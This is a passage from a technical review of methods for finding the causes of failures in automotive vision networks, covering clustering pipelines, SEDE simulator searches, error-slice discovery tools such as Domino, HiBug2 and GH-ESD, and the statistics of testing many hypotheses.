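The strongest argument for injection is that it provides a correct answer to compare the clusters with. It also lets researchers control how common each cause is, which they can't do with a fixed collection of natural failures. Some of the alterations are also realistic, since cameras shake and cabins get dark.

But the injected causes are easier to find than many natural ones. Noise, blur, darkness and scaling affect the whole image, and they make up 24 of the 29 combinations of network and cause. The alterations are also uniform. Every dark image has its brightness reduced by the same factor, while real light fades gradually from day to night. UMAP and DBSCAN can easily separate images at 30% brightness from images at 100%, but it's less clear how they would divide the images if every level in between were present.

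The injected cause is also often the most conspicuous feature of the image. A blur of 30 pixels removes most of the detail from a picture 320 pixels wide, so a method that groups images by appearance is almost certain to detect it. Natural failures may depend on something much smaller, such as a reflection that covers part of the pupil. If the images also differ in head angle and lighting, VGG-16 may group them by those differences and spread the reflections over several clusters. Tests on injected causes reveal little about this problem because other differences between the images are rarely larger than the injected one.

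The study applies each alteration alone, whereas natural causes interact. If a network fails only when a turned head and a shadow occur together, a pipeline might group the failures with other turned heads or with other shadows, and neither cluster would show that the combination matters. The study could have included such cases by altering images in two ways and keeping only those on which the network failed with both alterations together but not with either one alone.

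In their discussion of threats to validity, Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that they may have created the failures with their own approach in mind. They answer that the pipelines use no prior knowledge of the data, and they have published the data so that others can repeat the experiments or inject other causes. The first answer somewhat misses the point, because a pipeline that uses no prior knowledge of the data can still benefit if the researchers choose causes that suit it.

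The researchers also chose several settings in trials on the head-pose network, which is one of the six in the final comparison. These trials used the silhouette index rather than the known causes, so any unfair advantage is probably small. The researchers expect the pipelines to work outside cars because ImageNet covers many kinds of object, but they did not test this, because all six networks have automotive tasks.

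The study is therefore good evidence that VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN can separate visibly different conditions. Even with the test on the networks' own failures, it is weaker evidence that the pipeline can separate the causes of failure that arise naturally in a car.

### Tests with newer features

VGG-16 dates from 2014, and newer extractors might separate conditions that it confuses. Many recent studies use networks such as CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text to give a picture and its description similar feature vectors. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for examining detection errors, takes its features from BLIP-2, another network trained on images and text, and compresses them to ten dimensions with UMAP. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) normally uses CLIP but also tests its method with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on celebrity faces, to show that the method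 does not depend on one extractor.

The closest recent counterpart to the injection study is *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The researchers added motion blur, snow, rain and two kinds of blackout to photographs of dogs, each at four strengths from 20% to 80%. This range avoids some of the uniformity of the Luxembourg images. Their method combines features from a recent version of CLIP with UMAP and HDBSCAN, and a language model then describes each cluster in five words.

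Before clustering, they subtract the average feature vector of each image's class. Suppose a terrier on a sofa has the features (5, 3) and the average terrier has (5, 1), while a spaniel on a sofa has (1, 3) and the average spaniel has (1, 1). After subtraction, both dogs have (0, 2), so clustering can group them by the sofa rather than the breed. The same step might help with gaze images that cluster by direction instead of by cause, but it could also remove a real cause. If nearly all the images of one class were dark, subtracting the class average would remove most of the darkness.

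Alblas and colleagues cluster the correctly handled images along with the failures, so an engineer can compare the failure rate in a cluster with the rate elsewhere. The Luxembourg pipelines do not allow this comparison because they cluster only failures. Alblas's method identified the disturbances added to the dog photographs. On real images of military vehicles, it grouped pictures by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. The researchers conclude that the results do not yet justify fully automatic use.

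TNO chose HDBSCAN because it gave the highest silhouette score on the dog photographs. HDBSCAN did poorly with UMAP in the Luxembourg study, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, since the features differ and TNO used ten dimensions instead of two. A high silhouette score does not show that each cluster has a single cause.

The military images provide natural failures, but their causes are unknown. Other benchmarks have a similar limit. Zhang et al. (2025) note in *GH-ESD* that existing benchmarks mostly cover whole-image classification and simplified misleading cues. To get closer to natural failures with known causes in a driver-monitoring network, researchers could record the same people in the same poses with and without real sunglasses, at several light levels. If the network failed only when the sunglasses were on, researchers would know the cause without having drawn sunglasses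 onto the images. They could also find failures that occur only when sunglasses and poor light are combined.

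## SEDE, which turns clusters into simulator conditions

Fahmy and colleagues developed SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) to automatically describe the cause behind a cluster of images as ranges of simulator settings. Without such a description, an engineer has only a set of images, even if they all share the same cause. To estimate how often drivers encounter that cause, a safety analyst needs a measurable condition, such as a head turned by more than 50 degrees. An engineer who writes the condition by looking at the images may notice the turned heads but miss the angle of the light.

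SEDE is meant for failures on real photographs, which have no simulator settings. It searches the simulator for images that resemble the failing photographs and derives the condition from their settings. This search would be unnecessary if the failing images came from a simulator, because a rule-learning program could use their known settings directly.

The search starts from HUDD's clusters, which group failures by neuron relevance. SEDE's experiments used the original HUDD. Fahmy later extended it, partly by adding neuron activations, and the extended version covered all 29 injected causes in the tests used for the 99 pipelines.

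### Three searches for each cluster

SEDE represents an image as a list of settings, such as the angles of the head and the position of the lamp. A genetic algorithm starts with 25 such lists, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps the ones with the best scores. To score a list, SEDE renders the image, runs the network on it and computes its heatmap. It then calculates

cluster distance = (heatmap distance from the cluster's central image) / (radius of the cluster).

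The central image is the one with the smallest average distance to the others, and the cluster's radius is the distance from the central image to the farthest member. A generated image belongs to the cluster if its cluster distance is at most 1.

The first search looks for images that belong to the cluster but differ from each other in their settings. It tries to minimise this score:

- if the cluster distance is above 1, the score is the cluster distance;
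- otherwise, the score is 1 minus the distance in settings to the nearest other image in the population.

For example, if the radius is 0.1, an image whose heatmap lies 0.25 from the centre scores 2.5. An image at 0.08 belongs to the cluster, and if its settings are 0.2 away from those of its nearest neighbour, it scores 0.8. Members never score above 1, so the search rewards variety only once an image is in the cluster.

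The second search takes each image from the first as a target and looks for a similar image on which the network fails. It also minimises a score:

| Candidate image | Score |
|---|---|
| In the cluster, nearest to this target, network fails | Distance in settings from the target |
| In the cluster, nearest to this target, network is correct | 1 + (1 − loss) |
| In the cluster, but nearer to another target | 2 + distance in settings from the target |
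| Outside the cluster | 3 + cluster distance |

The loss is cross-entropy, which usually measures how little probability the network gives to the correct class, although Fahmy and colleagues describe it as the network's uncertainty. If the usual meaning applies, the search moves towards images that the network is close to getting wrong.

The third search starts from these failing images and, for each one, looks for a similar image that the network handles correctly. While a candidate near its target still fails, it scores 1 + loss + |1 − cluster distance|, which pushes it towards a correct output and the edge of the cluster. Once the network handles it correctly, its score depends only on how far its settings are from the target's.

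The printed formula for the distance in settings mistakenly gives the cosine similarity, which is highest for identical images, so the first search would reward duplicates. The thesis repeats the formula, but the reported results make sense only if the software subtracts the similarity from 1.

### From images to a rule

SEDE now has up to 25 failing and 25 correctly handled images for each cluster, along with the settings for each image. It passes these to PART, a rule learner that produces an ordered list of if-then rules. PART builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images and repeats the process with the rest.

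Fahmy and colleagues give this example from a head-pose network:

1. If the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, the network fails.
2. If it is turned by less than 13.34 degrees, the network is correct.
3. If it is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30, the network fails.
4. If it is tilted by 60 degrees or less, the network is correct.
5. In all other cases, the network fails.

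PART uses the first rule that applies. For a head turned by 40 degrees and tilted by 20, that is rule 4, which predicts a correct output.

SEDE combines the rules that predict failure into one logical expression. The published version is long, but it simplifies to

turn > 50.34, or (turn ≥ 13.34 and tilt > 60).

The 30-degree threshold in rule 3 has disappeared because rule 5 predicts failure for the same tilted heads when they are turned less than that. An analyst who read only rule 3 might wrongly conclude that a turn of 30 degrees matters.

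PART leaves out any setting that doesn't help separate failing images from correct ones. In the example, all the images show a person looking up, so PART leaves out the head's vertical angle. SEDE therefore adds the range that each omitted setting covers in the failing images, which here gives "and the head is raised by more than 10 degrees".

The complete condition describes a driver who is looking up and has turned so far that her left eye is barely visible, or has turned less but tilted her head strongly. An analyst could look for these poses in recordings of drivers. If they occur in 0.5% of images (an invented figure) and the network fails on half of those, they add 0.25 percentage points to the field failure rate. The analyst could also drop the tilted-head case if drivers rarely tilt their heads that far, but would first need to know how the simulator's tilt angles correspond to real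 ones, since the paper describes any tilt up to 60 degrees as "not tilted".

Using the condition to switch off a function in the car would be harder, because the condition refers to the true angle of the head, which the head-pose network gets wrong in these images. The car would need another way to measure the angle.

The added ranges can also make the estimate of exposure too low. One of the two simulators has 23 settings, including freckles and iris size. Suppose 20 of them have no effect on the failure, and their values in 25 failing images are independent and uniformly distributed. On average, the range from the lowest to the highest value of each setting would cover 24/26, or 92%, of the possible values. All 20 ranges together would admit only 0.92²⁰, or about a fifth, of the images that meet the real condition. An analyst who applied the whole expression would therefore underestimate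 the exposure by a factor of about five. It would be better to leave out the ranges that seem irrelevant, then render some images outside them to check that the failures still occur.

### How often the expressions pick out failures

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and a face-landmark network, all trained mainly on simulated images and then fine-tuned on real ones. The IEE-Faces simulator has 13 settings, and the more realistic IEE-Humans has 23. HUDD grouped the failures on real test images into 31 clusters. The head-pose test images all show the same person, so an unfamiliar face could again be a cause that every failure shares.

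SEDE's first search produced images belonging to 27 of the 31 clusters, compared with 23 for the standard genetic algorithm NSGA-II and 26 for a version designed to increase variety. The second search found no failing images for one of the 27 clusters, which left 26 expressions.

For each expression, the researchers rendered 500 images with settings chosen at random from its ranges. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on 500 random images from the simulator's test set. The table shows their results converted to failure rates, along with the failure rate on real test images.

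| Network and simulator | Expressions | Failures inside them, average (range) | Failures on random simulated images | Failures on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 7 | 50% (20–94%) | 13% | 48% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 10 | 51% (33–66%) | 15% | 49% |
| Face landmarks, IEE-Faces | 9 | 74% (61–98%) | 57% | 20% |

For 25 of the 26 expressions, images that matched the expression had a significantly higher failure rate than random images. The exception was an expression for the landmark network, with a failure rate of 61% against 57% for random images. Fahmy and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell by at least 30 percentage points on average. This is about right across all 26 expressions, but the average drop for the landmark network was 17 points.

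The average failure rate of 50% for head pose means that the network correctly handled half of the images that met the condition. Either the ranges are too wide, or the failure also depends on something that the expression doesn't capture. An expression with a failure rate of 94% describes when the network fails much better than one with a rate of 20%, although both count as successes in the test.

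Random images are also an easy baseline to beat. Each network had already processed more than 2,000 simulated test images with known settings, and PART could have learned rules from the failures among them without any search. Fahmy and colleagues say this is sufficient when the test images are simulated. Those rules might have identified regions with equally high failure rates with almost no extra computation. The experiment didn't test them, so it doesn't show what SEDE gained by starting from real failures.

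### Changing one setting at a time

With a simulator, an engineer can easily change one factor and keep the rest fixed, which clustering cannot do. For example, the engineer can turn the head in a failing image back by five degrees, leave the lamp, camera and face unchanged, and run the network again.

SEDE comes close to this in its third search, which pairs each failing image with a similar one that the network handles correctly. But several settings can change within a pair, and some can change a lot even when the images count as similar. This is because cosine distance depends mostly on the settings with the largest numbers, and the printed formula doesn't rescale them. For example, considering only head angle and lamp position, changing the head angle from 10 to 50 degrees gives a distance of 0.003 if the lamp's position is recorded as 500, but 0.07 if it is recorded as 5. PART also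 doesn't use the pairing and treats the images as one pool, so the rules it learns are associations between settings and failures.

The test with 500 images per expression supports the limited causal claim that, within the simulator, moving the settings into an expression's ranges makes the network fail more often. Hidden differences between drivers cannot explain the higher failure rate, because the researchers chose the settings at random within the ranges. The test applies to each expression as a whole, so it doesn't show which of the ranges are necessary.

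An engineer could find that out by taking 50 failing images and rendering each with the head turned by 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 55 degrees, keeping everything else fixed. Rendering these 550 images would take about three hours with IEE-Faces, at 20 seconds per image, or about 15 hours with IEE-Humans, at 100 seconds per image. To test whether a turned head causes failures only in combination with a certain light, the engineer would vary both and compare all four combinations of high and low values.

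The effect of changing a setting is harder to interpret when that setting is what the network has to recognise. Turning the head can move it into another pose class, which changes the correct answer as well as the image, so the failure may disappear because the network's unchanged output is now right. Changing the light avoids this problem because it does not change the correct answer.

### Causes without a setting

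SEDE can only describe causes in terms of the simulator's settings. Only one cluster had simulated images but none that made the network fail. The researchers suspect that jewellery caused that cluster's failures, and IEE-Humans cannot draw jewellery. The simulated images still had heatmaps similar enough to belong to the cluster, so an image can evidently belong to a cluster without containing the cause of the cluster's failures.

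SEDE could also return a misleading expression, which would be worse than finding nothing. For example, neither simulator lists a setting for sunglasses. Suppose that sunglasses cause a cluster of real failures and that most of the drivers in it have also turned their heads. SEDE might find simulated images with turned heads on which the network fails for some other reason. It would then report a head angle without mentioning sunglasses, and the 500-image test would confirm that the network often fails at that angle in the simulator.

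A check on real images could expose such a mistake. The head-pose photographs come from BIWI, a public collection with measured head angles, so the researchers could have checked whether the head angles in a cluster's failing photographs satisfied its expression. They could also have compared the failure rates of photographs that did and did not satisfy it. They report neither, and they measured failure rates inside the expressions only on simulated images.

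This matters because the networks fail at very different rates on real and simulated images. The head-pose networks fail more than three times as often on the real test images as on the simulated ones, while the landmark network fails almost three times as often on the simulated ones. Some of the difference may come from the people and poses in each set, but a failure rate measured in the simulator cannot be used as an estimate of the rate in a car. Retraining on images generated from the expressions did improve accuracy on real images, which is indirect evidence that the expressions capture something relevant.

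### Hours of rendering

The three searches took an average of 80 hours with IEE-Faces and 400 hours with IEE-Humans. These times must be for one cluster, because rendering 25 images in each of 100 rounds alone takes about 14 hours with IEE-Faces. Searching all 11 IEE-Humans clusters one after another would take about six months, though running the searches in parallel on more machines would be faster.

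Fahmy and colleagues consider 20 hours acceptable for a safety-critical system. With IEE-Humans, the first search had found members of every cluster by then, but they were only about a fifth as varied as after 200 hours. Stopping early therefore increases the risk that PART will learn from accidental similarities.

Parts of SEDE depend on HUDD's heatmaps and could change with another method. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues say in the code's documentation that SEDE might be used with any clusters. For SAFE's clusters, for example, an engineer could replace the heatmap distance with the distance between VGG-16 features. The search could then find images that resemble the failures without access to the network's internals, although rendering would take as long as before.

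### Generative models

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) combines a search over simulator settings with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which converts each simulated image into a realistic one before the network under test processes it. A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones, until the first produces convincing images.

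The researchers tested this on a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. In two case studies, their method found the largest number of diverse images with the worst accuracy, compared with a leading GAN-based testing method and several other baselines. They recommend always adding a trained GAN to this kind of search. The GAN makes the images more realistic but does not add settings that the simulator lacks. An engineer who has no setting for sunglasses still cannot add them, even if the GAN makes skin look real. The GAN may also alter details that the settings should hold fixed, so an engineer who varies one setting should check that the converted images differ only in that setting.

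*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) extends the approach to simulators that cannot supply the correct output for an image. Its method, ORBIT, searches for realistic and varied images likely to make the network fail. For safety analysis, the researchers recommend clustering the results after the search, whereas SEDE starts with clusters of known failures and then searches. ORBIT can reach situations absent from the test set, but because the simulator doesn't supply correct outputs, someone must label the images to confirm which ones are failures.

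Other researchers use photographs instead of a simulator. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) repaints parts of road photographs to find rare failures in object detection, using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. An image-to-text model then writes captions meant to explain why the detector failed. These captions could describe causes that no simulator has a setting for.

The captions are not yet reliable as diagnoses. The image-to-text model tended to treat unaltered photographs as detection failures, and it often reported failures on generated images that the detector had handled correctly. It consistently described the cars and trucks in the pictures, but correctly describing a truck in fog does not show that the fog caused the failure. An engineer could test such a caption much as Fahmy and colleagues tested their expressions, by generating several hundred images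 of trucks with fog and several hundred without, and comparing how often the detector misses the trucks.

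## Error slices in object detection

HUDD, SAFE and the 99 pipelines cluster only failures, so they cannot show whether a shared condition raises the failure rate. Fifty failures with sunglasses are weak evidence that sunglasses raise the failure rate if 1,000 test images show them, because a 5% failure rate is barely above the gaze network's overall 4%, and chance alone would produce at least 50 failures about one time in fifteen. If only 100 test images show sunglasses, the network fails on half of them, which chance does not plausibly explain.

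Error-slice methods also use the images that the network handled correctly. An error slice is a subset of the data that can be described and has a higher failure rate than the rest. The description matters because the set of all failing images has a failure rate of 100% but doesn't show why the network fails.

### Cluster first or tag first

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, cluster correct and incorrect images together. Their method represents each image by its CLIP features, its correct label and the network's prediction. It assumes that every image comes from one of several slices, each with its own typical features, labels and predictions, and scores how well an image fits slice j by

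P(j) × P(features | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ.

The exponent γ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get. Suppose an image fits two slices equally well except that its wrong prediction has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. With γ = 1, the image fits the first slice three times as well, and with γ = 10, about 59,000 times as well. A large γ therefore produces slices that each contain one kind of mistake, even if the images within a slice look less alike.

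Domino describes a slice by averaging its features, subtracting the average of its most common class and picking the closest phrase from a list of thousands. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first phrase named the right slice in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

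One of their results bears on the choice between HUDD and SAFE. On photographs, CLIP's features identified the weak slices of trained networks more precisely than the networks' own features did, by almost 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when a network relied on a misleading cue, which is where examining the network's internals should help most.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) recommends tagging images before finding slices, the reverse of Domino's order, which it calls "slice-then-tag". A model that processes both images and text proposes attributes of the object, its background and the whole image, then tags every image for each attribute. A program computes the network's performance on each combination of tags, so every slice has a description from the start and includes the images that the network got right.

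The number of tag combinations grows quickly with their length. Twenty attributes with four tags each give 80 single tags, 3,040 pairs and 72,960 triples. HiBug2 drops any combination with fewer than ten images, along with all longer combinations that contain it, since adding a tag cannot make a slice larger. This saves a lot of computation, but HiBug2 then misses any cause that affects fewer than ten images.

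Wrong tags can also hide a weak slice. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, take their attributes from a description of the conditions in which the system should work, and use CLIP to assign the tags. If the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the network's failures, then

observed failure rate = p × rate with the condition + (1 − p) × rate without it,

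where p is the share of tagged images that really show the condition. If a network fails on 50% of images with sunglasses and 4% of the others, and only 40% of the images tagged "sunglasses" really show them, the observed rate is 22.4%. The researchers check 60 samples per attribute by hand to estimate p and then solve for the true rate.

A test of the correction used celebrity portraits and a network that should recognise a person in each. For women wearing hats, CLIP's tags gave a failure rate of 38%, the correction raised it to 61%, and the dataset's own annotations gave 69%. The correction can also overshoot, as it did for people with a hat and no beard (69% instead of 51%). Without the correction, the worst slice would have been people with hats and pale skin, although CLIP cannot recognise pale skin reliably.

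On the same portraits, Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the network's failures. So many failures are unlikely to have had one cause. The tag-based method gave more specific slices, but Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that it can find weaknesses only along the dimensions they name in advance. Their correction also assumes that the tagger and the network make unrelated mistakes, an assumption their experiments did not always support. On the road, a distant pedestrian in poor light is likely to be hard for both.

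### Many objects in one image

A gaze image shows one eye and has one correct output, whereas a road image may show twenty cars, of which the detector misses one. If a program counts the whole image as a failure, crowded streets look difficult whether or not the cars in them are harder to detect. For example, a detector that misses each car with an independent probability of 5% would fail on 5% of images with one car and 64% of images with twenty.

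Counting errors object by object requires two rates. The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to find, and the false alarm rate is the share of detections that are false. The cause of a miss or false alarm may lie outside the object's bounding box. In one of *VISLIX*'s examples, a false detection covers three barrels, and only a wider view shows that they are in a motorcycle's sidecar.

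VISLIX combines the features of each bounding box with those of a region twice its size. It clusters the misses and false alarms, then adds the correct detections that lie close to each cluster, so that each cluster has a precision (the share of detections that are right) and a recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds).

Precision and recall for a slice can rest on very little data. An expert who suspected that snow was a problem searched for cars in snowy weather and selected five false alarms and eight misses. VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which imply only three correct detections. The detector as a whole scored about 0.80 and 0.78. The search covers only failures, and VISLIX adds a correct detection only if its features are close to those of the failures. The count may therefore leave out snowy cars that the detector found easily, so 0.27 is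 not the share of snowy cars it finds.

### How GH-ESD forms and tests hypotheses

GH-ESD, which Zhang et al. developed at Apple, starts by generating hypotheses about possible failures. A large language model lists reasons why a detector might fail at a given task, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model also describes regions in a sample of the data, and the language model turns recurring conditions in these descriptions, such as occlusion by a person, into more hypotheses.

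GH-ESD then checks each hypothesis against individual objects, including those that the detector found correctly. It gives the vision-language model the coordinates of a box and asks whether that region matches the hypothesis. The matching score is

score = e^Y / (e^Y + e^N),

where Y and N are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". If Y is 2 and N is 0, the matching score is 0.88. Asking about a region made a clear difference for the one hypothesis on which Zhang et al. compared the two approaches, "faces partially hidden by objects". Eight of the ten best matches were right, compared with six when GH-ESD judged whole images.

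The last step is a trend test. GH-ESD keeps the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score and moves a window along the list. Within each window, it fits a straight line to the failures as a function of the matching score. If the slope in any window exceeds 0.2, it accepts the hypothesis as an error slice. If hidden faces cause misses, the detector should miss more of the faces that match the description best.

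A window needs only five objects, so a steep slope can easily occur by chance. Suppose the five scores are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the detector fails on one object. If that object has one of the two highest scores, the slope is 1 or 2, far above the threshold. A random failure would hit one of those two objects 40% of the time, and taking the steepest of many windows makes a steep slope by chance even more likely.

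The test also ignores objects that score below 0.5, which are the ones without the condition. This leaves out the difference in failure rate between drivers with and without sunglasses, which is the reason to suspect sunglasses. If every driver in sunglasses scored about 0.95, the test would show no real trend, even if the failure rate was 50% for them and 4% for other drivers. An engineer should therefore compare the failure rates as well.

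Zhang et al. report that the trend test outperformed a simple failure-rate threshold by an average of 3.7% in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They also tried a version based on rank correlation, which requires a correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. This version scored 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope-based one. The rank-correlation version seems the better choice because it at least estimates how often chance would produce such a trend.

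### The GESD benchmark

To test GH-ESD, Zhang et al. built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images in COCO (everyday photographs), KITTI (driving scenes) and a set of faces. They ran four detectors (YOLO, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and DETR) and collected their misses and false alarms. Three experts defined 21 detection slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to 21 further slices for segmentation. The detection slices include partly hidden cars and people inside cars that a detector missed, and dumpsters that it mistook for trucks.

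The main score, precision at 10, measures how many of the ten objects that best match a discovered slice belong to the true slice. The table also gives the scores for 5 and 20 objects. FACTS clusters image features, and HiBug is an earlier version of HiBug2.

| Method | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 with GH-ESD's language model | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
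| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| FACTS | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

GH-ESD did better on misses (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64). It barely led HiBug2 at five objects but clearly led at ten and twenty. But even twenty objects are a small part of some slices. The slice of red traffic signs that a detector mistook for stop signs has 2,449 members, so a perfect score on twenty objects is weak evidence of how many of them GH-ESD would find.

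HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, compared with 102 for GH-ESD. Zhang et al. used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge which slices matched the experts' descriptions. By its judgements, 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. Gemini-2.5-Pro had also been used to help write GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgements may have been biased towards their wording.

The benchmark is easier than real data in one important respect, because the researchers replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined slices. Every remaining failure therefore has one of the experts' explanations, so no unexplained failures can produce a misleading trend.

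The experts had defined no slice for distance, so failures on distant cars stayed in the data only if the cars also belonged to another slice, such as partly hidden cars. This may explain why GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" as an error slice.

### Repairing a bicycle detector

Zhang et al. then used one slice, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to improve a Faster R-CNN detector. They searched COCO's training images for matching bicycles and retrained the detector with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups of examples on which the network does badly. Mean average precision (mAP), which summarises misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.20 to 33.59 for bicycles. Ordinary retraining on the same bicycle images reached only 28.58.

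The slice may not have caused this difference. The GroupDRO run used five times the learning rate of ordinary retraining, so each training step could change the network more, but its group weights hardly changed. At each step, GroupDRO multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.00001 × loss), where the loss measures how badly the network does on that group. The published settings give about 2,000 steps, so a group whose loss was always 1 higher than another's would end up with only 2% more weight.

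All groups also started with equal weight, which alone can give bicycles more influence than they have in ordinary training. A fair control would have used the same learning rate and the same kind of groups, but with randomly assigned slice labels. Zhang et al. also report the score for all bicycles, not the miss rate on partly hidden ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether those misses became rarer.

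VISLIX's retraining experiment had a better control, one more round of training on the original data, which lowered a person detector's mAP from 75.4 to 72.7. The same amount of training on images chosen to resemble eight error slices raised it to between 78 and 79. The choice of images therefore mattered, but the result doesn't show which of the eight diagnoses were right.

### Where descriptions mislead

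A description lets an engineer search for more examples, as Zhang et al. did in COCO. But GH-ESD can find the right objects and still describe them wrongly. One of its segmentation slices had a precision of 0.9 for aeroplanes that the network had outlined too large because they were partly hidden, but GH-ESD described them as "airplanes with custom paint jobs". An engineer who relied on that description would collect pictures of painted aircraft rather than partly hidden ones.

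VISLIX's explanations had similar problems. For one slice, its language model generated the explanation that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. The researchers thought it more likely that the towels and pillows had hidden part of the dog, or that the detector had found only part of it.

The available vocabulary limits which causes a method can name. Domino can use only the phrases on its list, and tag-based methods can use only their attributes. GH-ESD generates its own phrases, but it depends heavily on a language model's own hypotheses about what will go wrong. Its precision at 10 was 0.62 with only those hypotheses and 0.21 with only hypotheses drawn from the images. None of its segmentation hypotheses matched the slice of surfboards on land. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which builds on networks that first predict a set of named concepts, leaves incomplete and noisy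 concept sets to future work.

Vision-language models can also misjudge whether an image matches a description. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that, on driving images, these models often treat a negated question like its affirmative version, and that rewording a question can reverse the answer. A hypothesis such as "cyclist without lights" could therefore match cyclists with lights. Engineers can check for this by also testing the opposite hypothesis and confirming that the matching scores fall.

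*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for wrong answers to simple visual questions. Either the model's last layer does not represent the relevant information in a readily usable form, or it does but the model fails to connect the information to the right word. Rewording a hypothesis might help in the second case but probably not in the first.

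### Testing many hypotheses at once

If an engineer tests 1,000 conditions that have no effect and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00005. The stricter limit excludes nearly all chance findings but may also exclude real causes that affect few images.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i / m, where i is its position in the list. It accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. Suppose five hypotheses have these p-values:

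| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The engineer would accept four hypotheses without a correction, but only the first with Bonferroni. If the tests are independent, Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses to at most 5%. Zhang et al. report that the rank-correlation version of GH-ESD remained stable under this procedure. The procedure cannot be applied to their default slope test, which produces no p-values.

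An engineer who forms a hypothesis by looking at failures needs new images to test it, because no statistical correction can make up for testing it on the same ones. If eight of ten misses show a red car by chance, a test on those images will still confirm that red cars are a problem.

### Conditions that occur together

Errors in a slice called "sunglasses" may be caused by glare rather than sunglasses, since drivers tend to wear sunglasses in bright sun. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of tag-based slicing in general. A fixed test set covers some combinations of factors poorly, which makes it hard to isolate the factor responsible. If the set contains no drivers wearing sunglasses in the shade, no analysis of its images can show whether sunglasses or glare caused the errors.

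In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on camera images and another on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They recorded whether each detector found each of about 400,000 objects in a fixed set of driving data. The table gives miss rates calculated from their results for 187,544 objects in the nuScenes dataset. The last column shows how often both detectors would miss an object if their misses were independent.

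| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Distance only partly explains why the two detectors fail together. Within every distance band, both miss the same object more often than they would if their failures were independent. Some of this may come from differences in distance within a band, and some from other shared conditions, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian from both sensors. Because these are dependent failures, multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the risk that both detectors miss an object.

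Distance is also correlated with the number of laser points that hit an object, since distant objects receive fewer. Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict which detectors would find an object, then measured how much each attribute contributed to its predictions. Distance ranked second overall, behind the number of points, but it ranked fourth for objects within 10 metres and first for those beyond 50 metres. The combination of distance and point count also contributed more than viewing direction alone, so a search through single tags would miss part of the pattern.

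With so many objects, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the failure rates in two halves of the nuScenes data were 4.0% and 4.3%, the difference would be highly significant but perhaps too small to matter. The researchers therefore report effect sizes along with Bonferroni-corrected tests.

A detector that combines both sensors gained 1.1 points of mAP when it was given a map of where each sensor is reliable. This experiment included the kind of control that the bicycle experiment lacked. Retraining without the map added only 0.3 points, and a random map lowered mAP by 0.2. This is good evidence that the map contains useful information about the failures, but it doesn't establish what causes any particular miss.

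The data have no labels for the lighting or weather around individual objects, so if the camera detector misses a pedestrian 40 metres away at night, the analysis can attribute the miss to distance but not to darkness.

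## Checking a diagnosis with human readers and retraining

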